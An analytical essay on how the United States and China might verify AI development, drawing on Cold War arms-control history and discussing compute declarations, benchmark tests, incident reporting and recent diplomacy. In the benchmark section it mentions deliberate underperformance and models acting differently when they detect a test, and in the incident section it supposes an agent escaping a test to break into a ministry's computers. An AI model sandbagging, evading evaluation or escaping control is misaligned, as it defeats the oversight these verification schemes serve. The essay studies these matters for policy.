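History supports the theory well. After the Gulf War, Iraq kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Inspections could also have exposed Saddam's security arrangements, because the office that had concealed the weapons work also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly penetrated earlier inspection teams. Readers who treat every refusal to disclose as an admission will sometimes make the same mistake as the American officials.

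Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could see them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain's Admiralty feared they would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty became possible after American officials narrowed the demand to one factory and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals wanted secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

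The trade-off is at least as strong for AI. Counting American launchers did not teach a Soviet inspector how to build one, but an inspector who learns how a company trains its best model may be able to help a rival copy it. Coe and Vaynman's argument fits disclosure less well in another respect, because it explains why states don't limit weapons. A state that has promised only to disclose its activities has no limit to break, though it may still gain from surprise.

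### A data centre does not look like a weapon

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) repeats their comparison of missile silos with biology. A silo has an obvious purpose, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a factory full of trade secrets.

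A technology can also move from the easy group to the hard one. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons well enough that a treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the civilian Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and American negotiators couldn't find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. The two sides never agreed on a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

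The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a military planning system, and the same model can serve as both. Vaynman and Volpe are therefore pessimistic about limits on military AI. They suggest that states agree on how to behave instead, because other states can see the effects of behaviour, though only after any damage is done.

Their pessimism applies more to models than to hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a cooling system, all of which are hard to hide. Daley therefore places large-scale computing somewhere between the silo and the fermenter in how hard it is to hide.

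### Three inspections or seven

Even if two states agreed on what to inspect, they would still have to decide how much checking was enough. The nuclear test ban talks show that science can do little to settle that question.

Seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete test ban required some visits to suspicious sites. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept inspections, and Moscow offered two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the dispute, reports that the American demand fell within weeks from 10–12 inspections to 10, and then to 7. The *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the US government's Office of the Historian, notes that the Kennedy administration was divided over how many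 it needed.

No expert could have determined the right number of inspections, because that depends on how much risk a government will accept. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five are secret tests. Three random inspections have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first, but better odds still wouldn't establish that seven inspections were enough and three were too few.

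The two sides never resolved their disagreement. They left underground tests out of the treaty they signed in August 1963, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The treaty therefore covered only tests that they could already check for.

Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and concludes that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder. Opponents could use real technical problems for political ends. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley describes how critics of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. The standard for verification could also change without any change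 in the evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* records that the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter one of "effective" verification, and then judged the 1979 missile treaty inadequate.

Coe and Vaynman disagree about the cause. They argue that domestic politics becomes difficult only because each government refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The two explanations overlap, because a government's estimate of how much inspections will harm it is itself partly political. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders reassessed the danger of inspections largely by deciding not to believe their own generals. The peace research institute SIPRI made a related point during the Cold War, that political progress can reverse almost overnight while a technical problem stays solved.

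### Declaring a training run

Daley applies these lessons to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each state would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power on listed types of chip. Either state could train a model of any size, as long as it declared runs above that threshold and let monitors follow them.

Suppose Calder, in the United States, plans such a run for its next version of Larch. American law requires it to notify the government, which passes the notice to a technical office that the two countries operate together. Calder's data centre keeps records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and sends the office a narrow report based on them. The office compares the report with the number of chips Calder is known to own. If the chips were busy for two months and Calder had declared nothing, the office could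 ask for a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would have settled in advance what counted as a serious breach and how to respond.

The system has to work quickly. If the office discovers the run after Calder has finished and copied the model, China gets information but no warning. Other countries would also have to cooperate, since a company could rent chips abroad.

Daley worries most that attempts to solve one problem would make another worse. China might fear that daily reports would show when its military laboratories were busy, and offer monthly totals instead. American analysts could not then rule out a large run split among several companies. Senators who disliked the agreement would cite that doubt and demand visits, reviving China's original fear. Better AI would strengthen both sides of the argument and could make an agreement less likely, because software that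 finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports, including old ones that an intelligence agency has stored for years.

This argument is untested, since nobody has run such a system. But talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Vienna stalled in much the same way, over figures for individual divisions.

Daley calls his remedy filterability, or separability. Monitors should be able to extract the one fact the agreement requires without collecting collateral information, meaning anything else an inspection could reveal, rather than merely promising to ignore it. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. For example, a device at the data centre might report only "above the threshold" or "below the threshold", and give the host country a copy of everything it sent.

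The sensor at the Soviet missile factory and the covers over warheads under New START let inspectors check missiles while limiting what else they learned. AI is harder because even one-word answers, sent to a monitor every week for years, would show how often a laboratory trains large models. An analyst could combine them with electricity use, job advertisements and satellite photographs to learn more. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a hostile intelligence agency. Cryptography can limit what a single message reveals, but Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

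Daley therefore wants both countries to test monitoring equipment together before they take fixed negotiating positions. A panel accepted by both would try to defeat the equipment, keep its methods secret, and publish its conclusions with their margins of error. An international Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially.

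### What computing power measures

The amount of computing in a training run comes from a short multiplication:

> total calculations = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 calculations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 calculations in 90 days. It would pass the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws after about 29 days.

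A rival could check much of this. Sales records and visits give the number of chips, the chip design gives their top speed, and power use shows roughly when they were busy. The share of that top speed the chips achieved is harder to establish from outside. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the estimate for the 90-day run would range from 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26. An estimate that rough could reveal a huge undeclared run, but it couldn't settle a dispute about a run near the threshold.

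The larger difficulty is that computing power contributes to capability but doesn't measure it. If researchers found ways each year to get the same performance from a third of the computing, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 calculations to train today would take 10^26 in two years, and the state training it might no longer have to declare it. Lowering the threshold each year would help, but the parties would then have to agree each year on how fast methods had improved, which is among the things they most want to hide.

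Tests by McFadyen and colleagues showed that a model can also perform better after training if its owner gives it more computing power for each task. A state that steals a finished model needs no training run.

Using computing power as a stand-in for AI capability resembles the Cold War practice of counting launchers instead of warheads. A missile's size firmly limits how many warheads it can carry, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a given amount of computing will produce in three years. A declared training run is best read as a sign that a large model is coming, and it is useful because it is available before the model exists.

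### Scores, military tests and incidents

States could declare other things as well, each of which fills some of the gaps that computing power leaves.

| What a state declares | What it reveals about capability | How a rival could check it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The scale of an effort, before the model is finished | Chip inventories, power use, protected records, visits | Better methods need less computing for the same ability |
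| Scores on shared benchmarks | That a model can do at least this well | Witnessed tests with fresh questions | Models outgrow the test, and further training changes them |
| Red-team findings on military models | Where a system fails and how carefully its owner tested it | Hardly at all without access to the system | Any update may fix a fault or introduce one |
| Incidents | What a system actually did outside a test | The victim's own records | A late report has little value as a warning |

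Benchmark scores come closest to measuring what a model can do. To make a score believable, a state could first give the other a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. A joint panel would then draw questions that neither side had seen, and observers would watch the test. As in New START's inspections, the state would commit itself before knowing what would be checked.

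AI tests are easier to manipulate than missile inspections. Once Russia opened a missile's nose, it could not understate the number of warheads inside. But a government that wants to look weak can lower its model's score by giving it poor prompts and little computing time, or by training it to fail. A digital fingerprint of the model can show that the panel tested the declared model, but not that the government has no better one running elsewhere. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes the scores less reliable. A high score can therefore alert a rival to a capability, but a low score provides little assurance that the capability is missing.

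A first exchange of scores needn't involve any secrets. American and Chinese testers could each run the same downloadable model on the same questions. If one team got 70% and the other 50%, they would know, before testing anything sensitive, that their methods differed. The missile declarations of 1979 were useful for a similar reason.

Findings about military models are the hardest to share. If a red team discovers that a certain kind of jamming makes an air-defence model misidentify aircraft, disclosing this to a rival would show it how to attack. A state could more safely describe its procedures, such as which decisions need a person's approval and whether it tests systems against false data before using them. It could also disclose faults found in retired systems, or faults that both countries' models are likely to have because they use similar methods.

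An annual exchange modelled on the one for European armies could collect such statements, but it would lack most of what makes that exchange informative. A brigade has a location, a strength and a number of tanks that visitors can count, whereas the number of copies of an AI model tells a rival very little because the model's owner can make a thousand more in an afternoon. The exchange could list the jobs that AI does in each army, though a rival would have to take most of the list on trust. The list might still stop one side from mistaking an automated response for one that was deliberately ordered.

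Incident reports require the least disclosure. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test and breaks into computers at a Chinese ministry. China would want to know quickly whether this was an attack. If an American official said only that it was an accident, China would learn little, because a guilty government would say the same. If the official also gave the times, the addresses the agent used and the files it opened, Chinese engineers could compare them with their own records. A match would not prove that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but a real attacker would undermine its own operation by promptly giving accurate details that help the victim remove the intruder.

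The main weakness of incident reports is that they may be incomplete. A state can't be sure that its rival reports incidents nobody else has noticed, including failures inside military systems. The reports also reveal only abilities that someone has already failed to control.

### Why a leader would tell a rival anything

States could declare chips, training runs or incidents, all of which can be counted. The common objection that AI is not a weapon anyone can count is fair against a treaty that limits the number of models, but much weaker against these declarations. No declaration, however, can give a total that represents a country's AI strength in the way that a warhead count partly represented Russia's nuclear strength.

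A more serious objection concerns incentives, because the country that is ahead has more to reveal and less to learn than its rivals. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, President Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump as saying the United States leads by a year or more. Daley concedes the point in part. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to join, and no monitoring technology will give it one.

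Daley's agreement makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to last and both would rather have warning than rush to respond to a surprise. Those conditions may hold. A government that thinks it is a year ahead can't be certain of being ahead next year, so it might want to secure a right to warning before it needs one. A rival with little information may also overestimate the leading state and act rashly. These reasons are more likely to persuade a cautious leading state than a confident one.

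The risks and benefits of disclosure depend on what a country discloses. If the leading country declares a training run, its rival may start one of its own. Reporting that an agent has escaped gives away much less and may prevent retaliation. The leading country probably also runs the most AI agents, so it has more accidents to explain.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that arms control agreements in general can't work because they are meant to stabilise the existing order, which Russia and China want to overturn. Washington and Moscow exchanged missile data for decades without agreeing on what a good world order would be, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But the exchange ended when one of them stopped finding it useful, and an AI exchange could end the same way.

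### What the United States and China agreed

The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China covers the easiest item on the list. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used nearly identical wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

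The two official texts differ slightly in terminology. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text refers throughout to "AI", as does *Urgent* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Both governments probably mean the same technology, but if one uses the channel for "super intelligence" incidents and the other for "AI" incidents, an official deciding whether to call has no shared definition to consult.

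The announcements don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or list what a report should contain. They don't commit either country to declare computing power, test results or military systems. The governments scheduled the next exchange of views for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but it concerns communication between their armed forces. Neither announcement describes a signed treaty on AI.

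Officials had discussed something more specific in preparatory talks in New York. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the talks covered sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) adds that the two sides had considered notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. That could become the channel's threshold, though each government interprets "national security" for itself. A useful first version would need only a few fixed entries: when the incident began, what kind of system caused it, whether it is continuing, which of the other country's systems it reached, and whom to call.

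### What the Manchester Compact would disclose

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and wants members to sign a Manchester Compact on AI at their summit that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should do good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

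The list places the duty to disclose on developers. It would not require states to declare their own computing power, military models or secret test results. As described so far, the Compact would extend something like the American and European disclosure laws to more countries rather than set up an exchange between rivals. That may be easier, since a government gives up few of its own secrets by making companies publish theirs, but it would leave out the systems that worry other governments most.

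Much depends on the proposed international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. These could include the definitions and minimum answers that the nuclear powers never agreed on for their reporting form, or they could be just another set of headings. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party can ease the conflict between openness and security by reporting only whether a state has complied. Such trust is hard to establish because states may fear that the monitor is biased or that spies have infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq. China might well have both fears about the British institute, since Britain is a close American ally.

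*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China. In September Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails, posting that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, says few people in the British government know what form the Compact will take. It expects Britain to avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

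That leaves most of a year for negotiation, which is little time to agree a treaty but enough for AI to change considerably. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham told Parliament the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. Governments could use the time to try out an incident form or compare scores on a public model, neither of which requires a signed agreement.
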